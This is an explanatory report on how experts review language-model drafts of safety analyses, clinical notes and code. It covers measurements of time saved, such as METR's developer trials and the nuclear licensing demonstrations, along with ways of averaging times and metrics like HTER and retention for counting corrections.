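# Expert review of language model drafts in high-stakes technical work: time saved, corrections needed and errors missed

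## How expert review of a model's draft works

Language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to write in answer to instructions, now produce first versions of safety analyses, clinical notes, software, scientific papers and legal arguments. The draft is the model's text before anyone has checked it. Where a mistake could do harm, the draft normally has to go through a reviewer, a qualified person who checks it, corrects it and answers for the result. Employers like this arrangement because checking ought to take less time than writing, but public accounts often don't include measurements of how much time it saves or what errors the reviewer misses.

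The US Department of Energy (2026) announced on 26 March 2026 that, in a licensing demonstration, the company Everstar's tool Gordian had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Gordian generated the 208-page document in one day. The department says a team typically needs four to six weeks for the same task. An expert then evaluated the document for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and the department credited it with quality, rigour and depth.

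The department did not say how many hours the expert spent, how many corrections the document needed, or how serious they were. It also did not report any later search for errors the expert had missed. Because the reactor is hypothetical, nobody will discover such errors by building from the document. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds some detail from a department spokesperson. The expert had described the result as what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", the engineering term for a first issue, which makes it hard to know how much more work the 208 pages needed before they could be submitted. The tool also had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. That confusion is serious because a reactor normally runs within the operating range and must not cross the safety limits.

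Time saved is the expert time a task takes without the model, minus all the expert time it takes with the model, including prompting, waiting, checking and correcting. The baseline is the same task done by the same kind of expert without the model. The department's figures of one day and four to six weeks are a running time for the software and a calendar time for a team of unknown size. Neither is a count of expert hours, so comparing them does not yet measure time saved.

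Its announcement also cited a recent study for the claim that AI could cut document development and regulatory review by as much as 50 percent. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same words, but it only proposes how to run an evaluation and gives 50 percent as a potential saving. Idaho National Laboratory did run a trial, using different software on one chapter of a safety analysis. The case study of that trial, also titled *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), reported savings of roughly 50 percent. The reviewing experts estimated that figure after reading the chapter, and nobody timed the work.

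### From the task to the signature, and after

The expert's work begins before the draft exists, because someone has to specify what the document must contain and which sources the model may use. For the Gordian demonstration, experts wrote what the department's spokesperson called "skill modules", which were instructions that told the model to cite its sources, set out the requirements for each section and mapped one set of regulations onto the other. Estimates of time saved should include the hours spent writing these instructions, though a team can spread those hours over later documents of the same kind. Putting too little work into the instructions tends to create more work later. In the Idaho trial, people who were not nuclear safety specialists wrote the prompts without the experts' input, and the reviewers then complained that some sections described particular systems when they should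 have briefly described the method.

The expert then waits, for a day in Gordian's case and perhaps a few minutes for a short report. The wait takes up expert time only to the extent that the expert cannot do something else meanwhile.

The reviewer then reads the draft through once to see whether it is the right document, whether it is coherent, and whether it has faults visible in the text itself. The Idaho reviewers found leftover prompt instructions, repetitive passages, and first-person remarks from the software about a section it had not finished. Experienced reviewers can also catch errors that require knowledge of the subject. One reviewer objected to a stated reactor power of 600 megawatts as wrong for a microreactor. Anyone who knows the test facility would also notice the error, because the facility takes reactors of 20 megawatts at most.

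Other errors look ordinary until the reviewer opens the source. The design document for the same facility limits leakage from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a given test pressure. The draft gave the limit as 10,500 in a sentence that otherwise reads well, and no source supported that value. This is a consequential error, meaning an error or omission that would change a decision or cause harm if it stayed in. The software ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. When Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same request to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both gave the right limit. Error counts from old models therefore go out of date quickly, but reviewers still need to check drafts against sources because they cannot tell from the text alone which draft contains the wrong number.

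Reviewers also have to check for missing information. The Idaho software could not read tables or images in its reference documents, and some of the parameters that reviewers found missing from the chapter were in those parts. Others were missing because the hypothetical design had not yet settled them. A reviewer who finds a gap has to work out whether the software could not read the information or the information is still undecided.

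A reviewer who finds a fault can correct the passage or have it redone. A correction is a change made because the draft was wrong or incomplete; changes of style do not count. The acceptance rate is the share of drafts, or of draft content, that reviewers keep without correction. A high acceptance rate can mean good drafts or careless reading, so it needs to be interpreted alongside other measures.

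Some organisations' review procedures specify when to keep a model's work and when to redo it. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes such a process for the European Train Control System, a signalling standard, where mathematical rules test whether the track data are correct. Each type of item that a model writes has an assigned reviewer, a reference to check it against and a set of faults that trigger rejection, such as a loop that runs one step too many or a number too large for the space the program allots it. A rejected item goes back for another attempt. The design is sensible, but the project has deferred its counts of accepted, rejected and reworked items and its figures for reviewer effort to a later paper.

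A reviewer who signs off on a draft takes responsibility for it. A working group of Engineers Europe, the European engineering body, wrote in its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) that responsibility for approving work is personal and that engineers cannot delegate it to tools. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), holds an engineer fully responsible however much AI helped, and requires detailed records of calculations, inputs and outputs to show that the engineer controlled the work.

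The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) rules on hypothetical cases. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an engineer who uses AI to draft a groundwater report and construction plans. The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with professional journals, but gives the plans only a cursory look before passing them on. The client then finds that dimensions are misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations are missing. The board accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, although it faulted the handling of the client's confidential data and the lack of citations. It found that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the plans, the standard a licensed engineer must meet before sealing a document.

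NSPE defines responsible charge as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing documents after they are prepared, without taking part in the design, does not satisfy it. This requirement may conflict with the Department of Energy's plan, reported by Nuclear News, to have AI tools write drafts and shift expert labour to refinement and review. An engineer who first sees the draft when it is complete could read every line carefully and still not meet the definition. Specifying the task therefore helps entitle the engineer to sign the work, and it can also improve the draft.

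Errors can still be found after release. In the NSPE case, the client happened to notice the missing safety features, which were escaped errors, meaning consequential errors still present in the work after review. Readers can also find errors quickly when the work is public and interesting. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). At least three of the manuscripts were therefore faulty, but the withdrawals don't provide an estimate of the total.

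An organisation that wants a better estimate can commission a blind audit, in which an independent checker examines finished work without knowing whether a model had a part in it. It can also plant deliberate errors, called seeded errors, in a draft and count how many the reviewers catch. The second method measures the detection rate, the share of consequential errors in drafts that reviewers find. Ordinary records cannot supply that figure because they don't include errors that nobody noticed.

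### High stakes and fluent text

Technical work is high-stakes when other people act on a document without redoing the work. A purchaser orders the valve size given in the report, and an operator runs the plant within the limits set in the safety analysis. Engineers Europe sorts uses of AI on roughly this basis. Formatting or summarising non-critical information needs a basic review, and a technical summary needs a competent engineer to check it against known data or standards. Anything that influences a design decision, a safety-critical element, regulatory compliance or a formal sign-off needs formal verification, traceable sources and independent review. A single draft can contain material that needs each of these levels of review.

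In nuclear licensing, the regulator, the NRC, also reviews applications very thoroughly. Sinha Roy and colleagues note in their proposal that it spent more than 250,000 staff hours on one application, from the reactor company NuScale. But the NRC is adopting AI too. Graham (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that, according to an NRC official, AI is shortening the agency's own reviews. Another NRC official said in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* that experts are "always validating, always looking at the outputs", but this does not show how much they catch.

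AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* opposes any use of the tools. It argues that licensing requires an operator to show that it controls the risks and to take responsibility for them, and that generative AI makes mistakes in the process more likely. The claim about mistakes is plausible for drafts. Whether it holds for finished applications depends on what reviewers find and how often people make mistakes without AI, and the March demonstration produced no data on either.

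Careful reading may not be enough to catch a model's errors. Clumsy or vague writing in a colleague's draft often shows where the writer was unsure, but models write smoothly whether or not the content is sound. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a proposal for scoring models on financial work, traces this to how models produce text. A model can write a number that looks right without having calculated it, and where evidence is lacking it tends to fill the gap with something plausible. It can also skip a step while doing the others well. Tools that hand the arithmetic to ordinary software, as the Department of Energy says Gordian does, should remove much of the problem of uncalculated numbers, but they do less to prevent missing steps.

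In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had models from that year write judgments for the Polish exam that qualifies members of the National Board of Appeal. The examining committee praised the style and language, and one model's text was nearly indistinguishable from a professional's, but the models cited statutes that do not exist and applied real provisions to points they had no bearing on. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people overestimate the reliability of model answers, and that confident phrases and greater length raise their trust, even when the longer answers are less accurate. This finding is about users in general, and experts may do better in their own field, but they are also open to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says and overlook its errors and omissions.

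All of this assumes that the model's output is a draft, which somebody will check. Output can also go straight into use, and a qualified person's name on it does not show that anyone checked it. The plans in the NSPE case carried an engineer's authority but had hardly been checked. Output can also go unchecked because there is too much of it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had notes, papers and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they released the whole collection unedited, stating that much of it remained unreviewed. Anyone who relies on an unreviewed paper from that collection is using unchecked output, however good the checked papers are.

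### An invented example: the relief-valve report

A pressure relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting by letting fluid out when the pressure gets too high. An engineer has to calculate how large the valve's opening must be and explain the calculation in a report. Suppose a firm has a language model draft these reports and a qualified engineer review each one. A typical consequential error would be using a flow rate from a superseded data sheet, which leads to a valve too small for the vessel. All the figures below are invented.

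| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Unaided work, per report | 300 minutes |
| Specifying the task and waiting for the draft | 15 minutes |
| Checking the draft | 75 minutes |
| Drafts that hold one consequential error | 20% |
| Detection rate | 80% |
| Correcting an error, once found | 50 minutes |
| Unaided reports that contain an escaped error | 2% |

The remaining drafts contain no consequential error, but the engineer does not know in advance which ones they are, so spends the full 75 minutes on every draft. The table includes the last row because engineers who work alone also make mistakes, and a fair comparison has to count them. The table does not estimate the harm from an undersized valve. The firm needs that estimate to compare with the break-even error cost, which is the harm from one escaped error, in expert minutes, above which a workflow that saves time but lets more errors through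 is no longer worthwhile.

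## Measuring the expert's time

The relief-valve example assumes that an engineer needs 300 minutes for an unaided report and 75 minutes to check a draft. A real firm would have to measure both figures. It could then state time saved as a share of the unaided time:

share of time saved = 1 − (average expert time with the model ÷ average expert time unaided)

If reports take an average of 300 minutes unaided and 120 with the model, the share of time saved is 60 percent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, uses the same definition and measures time from when a worker receives the task until they hand over the finished product. It is surprisingly hard to get comparable averages for work done with and without the model.

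### What a fair comparison needs

Both averages have to cover the same tasks, because people who get a new tool tend to take on more of the work it does well. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes. AI saves 25 percent of the time on the old day's work (six hours instead of eight) and 33 percent on the new day's work (eight hours instead of twelve).

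Both figures are valid, but they measure the saving on different sets of work, and the gap between them grows as the tool gets stronger. In METR's more extreme example, a code change that used to take five hours takes one. The saving is 40 percent on the old work and 67 percent on the new. The higher figure includes work that the engineer would not have bothered with when it took longer. The relief-valve firm can avoid the problem by listing the reports it needs before anyone decides which ones will use a model.

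The trial should use a coin flip to assign each report to the model or an engineer for drafting. If the engineers choose, they will probably give the model the routine vessels and keep the awkward ones, which will make the model look faster than it is. Random assignment spreads the awkward vessels across both arms of the trial, and chance differences between the arms tend to shrink as the number of reports grows.

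The engineers also have to comply with their random assignment. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The researchers assigned some of the referees who assess submitted papers to a policy that banned language models, and others to a policy that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of the referees under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Such breaches make the two groups more alike, so a trial will tend to understate the model's effects, good or bad. Referees who used models also tended to report spending less time, but the researchers did not time them.

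A study must measure time in both arms and include everyone who spends time on the work, including colleagues who handle it at later stages. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools. Programmers became more productive at coding. Once firms adopted AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, code review took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Measuring time only until the programmer submitted the code would have captured the time saved in coding but missed the extra time spent on review.

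Research on programming more widely shows a similar pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies reporting on time almost always favour AI. The main exceptions are the time until someone reviews a code change and the time until the project accepts it. Both include time in a queue, so they do not directly measure how long experts spend working. They do suggest that a study of drafting should keep measuring time through review and acceptance.

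### Running times and before-and-after figures

OpenAI announced that models complete the tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. Like the Department of Energy with Gordian, it was comparing running time with human time. Lijo points out that in the benchmark's own paper, the speed-up for GPT-5 is 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. Running time matters for a deadline, but a draft that takes four minutes to generate can need as much checking as one that takes a day.

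Many organisations have only their own records from before and after they bought the tool. These are better than running times because they can include expert hours, but over the same period staff also gain experience, the mix of work shifts, and someone improves the templates. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used logs from developers' code editors to count the characters they typed, as a stand-in for productivity. The count rose over time both for developers who used AI and for those who did not, so a manager who looked only at the AI users would have credited AI with the whole increase.

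The rise was steeper among the AI users, but they had chosen to use AI, and keen adopters may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Because firms adopted the tools at different times, Chen and Stratton can partly address this problem by comparing the change at a firm that has adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that have not. This removes trends that all the firms share, but not the effect of something else that happened at a firm just as the tool arrived, such as a reorganisation. Random assignment is therefore still better where a firm can manage it.

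### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known randomized trial of AI on real expert work tested tools that are now old. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR and paid them $150 an hour. All of them regularly contributed to large, mature open-source projects and had worked on those projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

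The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged about two hours each. They could use any AI tool on 136 of them and none on the other 110. Most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in models, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models at the time. They recorded how long they worked on each task, including fixes made after a colleague reviewed the code, but not the colleague's own time.

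Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent longer). Before starting the tasks, the developers had forecast that AI would shorten them by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20 percent, which was about 40 percentage points too favourable. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists predicted a 39 percent reduction, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

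Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent. On tasks where they could use AI, they also produced 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour of work, so counting lines would have suggested that AI had made them more productive.

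Developers predicted how long tasks would take quite well, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made. This makes sense, because a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel quicker.

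Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. Developers expected too much of the tools, knew their own projects very well, and worked in large and complicated code. The tools were also unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. An engineer who has sized relief valves for the same plant for years resembles these developers in some respects, so the result is a warning that experts can be slower with AI help. We can't infer from it how the models of late 2026 will affect experts' speed. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better tools might reverse the result.

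### Estimates from memory and surveys of rework

The developers in this trial also reported their own working times, but self-reporting is less of a problem for working times than for estimates of time saved. An expert who writes down a duration after finishing a task is keeping a record, and a screen recording can confirm it. To say how much time AI saved, the expert has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Surveys are the most common evidence on how AI affects developers' productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), and they mostly collect such guesses.

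People's estimates of the time they save have grown as the tools have improved. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed gain of three times, which would cut a task to a third of its former time. METR gives several reasons to doubt such estimates. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. Its own staff, who knew about the 40-point error in the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work. METR also examined seven respondents who said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

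Satisfaction is also a poor measure of time saved. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) describes a survey of 2,898 engineers who had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Of these, 86 percent were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60 percent reported saving less than an hour. The correlation between engineers' satisfaction and their claimed time savings was only 0.34. People can like a tool because it removes tedious work, which is a benefit but should not be counted as time saved.

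Surveys are more informative when they ask about the parts of a job separately. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69 percent of participants felt they spent less time overall on six development tasks. The largest reported drop was in time spent writing code. Reviewing was the only task on which the average participant did not report spending less time. The reported amounts may be wrong, but the pattern agrees with what Chen and Stratton found in firms' records.

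Some surveys cover rework, the time people spend fixing what AI produced. heise online's *Employees use AI-saved time to correct AI results* reports on two of them. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, surveyed 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies. About 85 percent said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but according to Workday, up to 40 percent of the time saved was lost to rework. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed 1,100 people who use AI at work. They estimated that they spent 4.5 hours a week on rework, though 92 percent said AI makes them more productive.

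These numbers are weak evidence for how much checking and correcting a draft needs. Respondents guessed both the time saved and the time lost, so the ratio of the two is no more reliable than the guesses. Someone who claims to save five hours a week may or may not have already subtracted the rework. Workday's category combines correcting errors with rewriting content and reviewing results. People would spend some time reviewing a colleague's draft too, but neither survey had a comparison group to show how much. Both companies also have products to sell to worried employers. The surveys do support the modest conclusion that many people notice extra work after the draft arrives, but the relief-valve firm can't use them to decide whether to plan for 75 minutes of checking or 150.

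*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* found a related pattern across studies of coding assistants, in which reporting formats that required less interpretation tended to contain more favourable productivity results. The number of favourable studies is therefore not very persuasive unless the reader also checks what each one measured.

### Why the follow-up trial is hard to trust

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to update its trial with newer tools and more people, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

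The design was much the same. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks, which were again randomly assigned to allow AI or not. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer) and by 4 percent for the new ones (from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer). Both intervals include zero effect.

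The larger problem is that the sample left out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. If many such tasks were left out, the trial missed the cases where AI saves the most time, and METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

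Developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Assigning tasks by coin flip prevents bias only if the tasks then stay in the trial. If developers abandon the longest unaided tasks, the average time for unaided work will be too low.

Time measurements had also become unreliable. Developers may work on something else while an agent runs, and several told METR that they found it hard to say how much time such a task had taken. Suppose that an engineer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on another report for an hour while it runs, and then spends 20 minutes checking its output. The first task took 30 minutes of expert time and 90 minutes of elapsed time. If the engineer logs 90 minutes, the record overstates the expert time threefold. When several agents run at once, the same hour can be counted toward several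 tasks.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the published data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. AI shortened tasks by about 6 percent across the whole sample, by 12 percent where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5 percent elsewhere. This difference fits METR's concern about bias, because developers admitted to withholding tasks on which they expected a large saving. TFD got a speed-up of 20 percent by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data. TFD also deliberately made choices that favoured a high number, so the figure only illustrates how large the bias could be. The true effect may be well above 20 percent, since nobody has data on the tasks that developers kept back.

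METR's latest experiment avoids these problems by leaving out the group that works without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant worked on the same task, making a script that trains a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active human time, which excluded time spent away from the task while the model worked. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which METR reports as a speed-up of 1.8 times.

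A fixed task prevents people from withholding work, and counting active time solves the problem of parallel agents. But the result compares one model with another, so it cannot show how much time either saves over unaided work, and a single task is little evidence about other tasks. An employer in a regulated profession may be better placed than METR was to compare aided with unaided work, because it can assign reports to engineers as part of their jobs instead of relying on volunteers. It will have to do so while its engineers still agree to write some reports unaided.

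### Which average to report

The method used to average the times can change the result. Suppose a firm tests a poorer tool than the one in the running example on two relief-valve reports, and suppose it could know how long each report takes with and without the tool. The simple report takes 100 minutes unaided and 160 with the tool. The complicated one takes 500 minutes unaided and 350 with the tool.

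The two reports take a total of 600 minutes unaided and 510 with the tool, so the tool saves 15 percent. This comparison, the ratio of means, counts every minute equally, so long reports carry more weight. The alternative is to count every report equally. The time ratios are 1.6 for the simple report and 0.7 for the complicated one, and their geometric mean, the square root of 1.6 × 0.7, is about 1.06. By that measure, reports take about 6 percent longer with the tool. The ordinary average of the two ratios is 1.15, or 15 percent longer.

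Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks from METR's first trial to see how much this matters in practice. Developers did each task only once, so there are no individual ratios to average. The usual method is to average the logarithms of the times in each arm and convert the difference back, which gives a ratio of geometric means. METR did this and also adjusted for how long developers had expected the tasks to take, because random assignment happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI arm.

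| Extra time with AI, METR's first trial | Adjusted for forecast length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of geometric means | 19% | 23% |
| Ratio of means | 24% | 34% |

Both adjusted figures are correct. The typical task took 19 percent longer, while total hours were 24 percent higher. The figures differ mainly because times varied more when developers could use AI, and a few very long tasks raise an ordinary mean much more than a geometric one. Lijo measures the spread of the logarithms as 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without. If times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the extra spread multiplies the ratio of means by exp((0.66² − 0.60²) ÷ 2), or about 1.04. Multiplying 1.19 by 1.04 gives roughly 1.23, which accounts for most of the difference.

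Lijo recommends the ratio of means because managers usually want to know how many hours they have saved. That seems right for a firm planning its engineers' workload. The geometric mean is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what to expect from a typical report. The choice of method can also make the model look better. For the returning developers in METR's second trial, Lijo gets a saving of 18 percent by one method and 25 percent by the other.

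An average can't show how often the model helps. Lijo calculated that the first trial's data are consistent with AI having shortened anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. The range is wide because nobody observed the same task with and without AI. A firm that wants to use models only for the reports where they help would therefore need to define the kinds of report before comparing them. If it picks out the successful kinds afterwards, some will have done well only by chance.

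Small trials also miss modest effects. Lijo estimates that METR's first design could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percent, and that detecting a 10 percent difference would have taken around 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers. The number of experts also matters, however many tasks there are, because one slow or enthusiastic person affects every task they do. When Lijo used a method suited to so few developers, the interval around the 19 percent slowdown widened slightly and just included zero. The relief-valve firm hopes to save more than half the time spent on each report, so it could detect that effect with far fewer reports, provided that several engineers take part.

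### Time and accuracy together

Completion time alone doesn't show whether an expert checked a draft quickly or hardly checked it. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get a model's draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. The first compares the draft with the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second accepts the draft because it looks good and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst saved 28 minutes more, but that brief still has two wrong figures. A trial of drafting therefore needs a blind audit of the finished work from both arms.

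Some of the timed studies also scored the results. Lijo collects several of them, including a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave business consultants GPT-4, a model from 2023. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 took 25 percent less time and produced better work. The researchers had also picked a task in advance that looked like ordinary consulting but the model handled badly.

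| Consultants, on the task the model handled badly | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

The consultants who had both the model and the overview were the fastest and the least accurate. They saved 30 percent of the time, but their rate of wrong answers rose from 15.5 to 40 percent. Judged by time alone, theirs would have been the best result of the three groups. Newer models would probably get this task right, but a given model will still do badly on other tasks that look routine to the expert.

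A model can improve experts' work even when it makes them slower. In a trial of physicians by Goh and colleagues, also in Lijo's collection, those who had a model spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5 percent higher for their reasoning. A hospital that judged the model by time saved would reject it, which might be a mistake given the higher scores.

In METR's first trial, the time developers spent on fixes after a colleague's review gives a rough indication of quality. Among the 230 tasks for which this time was recorded, it averaged 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't. The difference could easily be due to chance. The measure also reflects only the faults the colleague noticed, so it can't replace an audit.

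The British government commissioned a comparison closer to the drafting of technical reports, *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in April 2025. Two researchers from the Behavioural Insights Team each reviewed the literature on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK, using the same briefing and the same rules for including studies. One worked without AI, while the other used several AI tools and checked and edited the text the tools produced.

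The AI-assisted review took 23 percent less time overall and 56 percent less in the phase of analysing the selected studies, so timing only that phase would have more than doubled the reported percentage saving. The first AI-assisted draft was less fluent than the human one and needed more revisions, and according to the study, the tools still made errors that a person had to find. Only one researcher worked on each review, so the 23 percent could simply reflect a difference in how fast the two people work. The department calls the exercise a case study whose results do not generalise. A firm could use the same design and fix its main weakness by having several engineers write relief-valve reports both with and without the model, choosing at random which reports are written with it.

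## Counting and grading corrections

To find out how good the drafts are, the firm has to look at what the reviewers changed and why. Review time alone doesn't show this, because two engineers can each spend 75 minutes checking a relief-valve report even if one changes a single figure and the other rewrites half the text.

### Measures from translation research

Translators had this problem long before language models could write reports, because agencies gave them machine translations to correct, a job called post-editing. The translation researcher Hans Krings divided post-editing effort into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the work takes, technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to spot a fault and decide how to fix it. An engineer might spend 20 minutes working out whether a flow rate is current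 and then type one digit, which takes a lot of cognitive effort and almost no technical effort.

Technical effort is the easiest kind to measure, because software can compare the draft with the final text. Snover, Dorr and colleagues introduced a widely used measure in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006). A person edits the machine's translation until it is fluent and has the right meaning, changing as little as possible. Software then finds the smallest number of edits that turns the original into the edited version. In the form usually applied to post-editing, the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) is

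HTER = (words inserted + words deleted + words substituted + blocks of words moved) ÷ words in the edited text

A moved block of words counts as one edit, however long it is. Suppose a relief-valve draft contains the 12-word sentence "The valve must pass at least 4200 kilograms of steam per hour". Changing 4200 to 5200 is one substitution, so the edit rate is 1 ÷ 12, or about 8 percent. Moving "of steam" to the end of the sentence instead gives the same rate, even though the move has no practical effect and correcting the number might stop the firm from buying a valve that is too small.

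### KnowBench and the retention rate

Doctors now do something like post-editing when they check clinical notes that a model has drafted from a patient's visit. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, proposed to score such systems by how much of the draft survives:

retention = content of the draft kept in the final text ÷ all content of the draft

They call this quantity "Effort Reduction". For notes, they count tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and ignore formatting changes. Retention is a kind of acceptance rate, but software that compares two texts can't distinguish a correction from a rewording, so both lower retention.

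Kang and Zhang describe retention as the complement of HTER, which is only roughly true. Retention is the share of the model's words that the reviewer keeps, so it doesn't fall when the reviewer adds text, whereas HTER counts insertions as edits. Suppose a reviewer deletes eight words from a 400-word draft and adds a missing section of 100 words. Retention is 392 ÷ 400, or 98 percent, and HTER is 108 ÷ 492, or about 22 percent. A firm that looked only at retention would think the draft had needed little work.

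Overall retention was 97.99 percent across more than a million notes, signed over more than six months in 13 medical specialties. Primary care and psychology had the lowest rate at 96.8 percent, and nephrology had the highest at 98.9 percent. Also counting formatting changes would lower the overall figure to 95.7 percent at worst. Kang and Zhang work for Knowtex, which sells the system they measured.

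They also list six things that anyone reporting a retention figure should publish with it, and say they have not published all six. They withheld the share of delivered drafts that doctors signed, the share of each final note that came from the model, and how retention varied from note to note. Retention is calculated only from signed notes, so without the share signed, nobody outside the company knows how many drafts doctors gave up on. The model's share of each final note is also missing, so the million notes could include many like the 400-word draft above, with large additions that don't affect retention.

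The distribution is also missing, and it matters because an average of about 98 percent could mean that doctors changed one word in 50 in every note, or that they left 49 notes untouched and completely rewrote the fiftieth. The first pattern suggests small, scattered faults and the second suggests occasional severe failures, which a hospital would want to handle differently.

Kang and Zhang also acknowledge that some of the retained text is standard template wording that the doctor never intended to change. Some of it comes from the patient's previous note, and doctors often leave copied text in place without reading it. The paper doesn't break the results down by section, which would show how much of the assessment and history survived, as opposed to the boilerplate. The company also checks samples of signed notes for factual errors but keeps the results internal.

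Knowtex trains its model on doctors' corrections, which should reduce the kinds of error that doctors notice. Errors they routinely miss produce no corrections to train on, so retention can keep rising while those errors remain.

### Why edit counts mislead

A 2,000-word relief-valve report might contain only one dangerous error, a wrong digit in the flow rate. A reviewer who fixes it produces an edit rate of 0.05 percent. Another reviewer who dislikes the style of one error-free page and makes 150 edits to it produces a rate of 7.5 percent, so by this measure the second draft was 150 times worse. A third reviewer who signs the report without reading it gets perfect scores, with an edit rate of zero and a retention of 100 percent.

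Kang and Zhang propose detecting unread drafts by comparing retention with active review time, since high retention after almost no review time is suspicious. They don't report any review times. The check is still useful for a firm, though it would not catch a reviewer who reads for an hour and misses a wrong digit.

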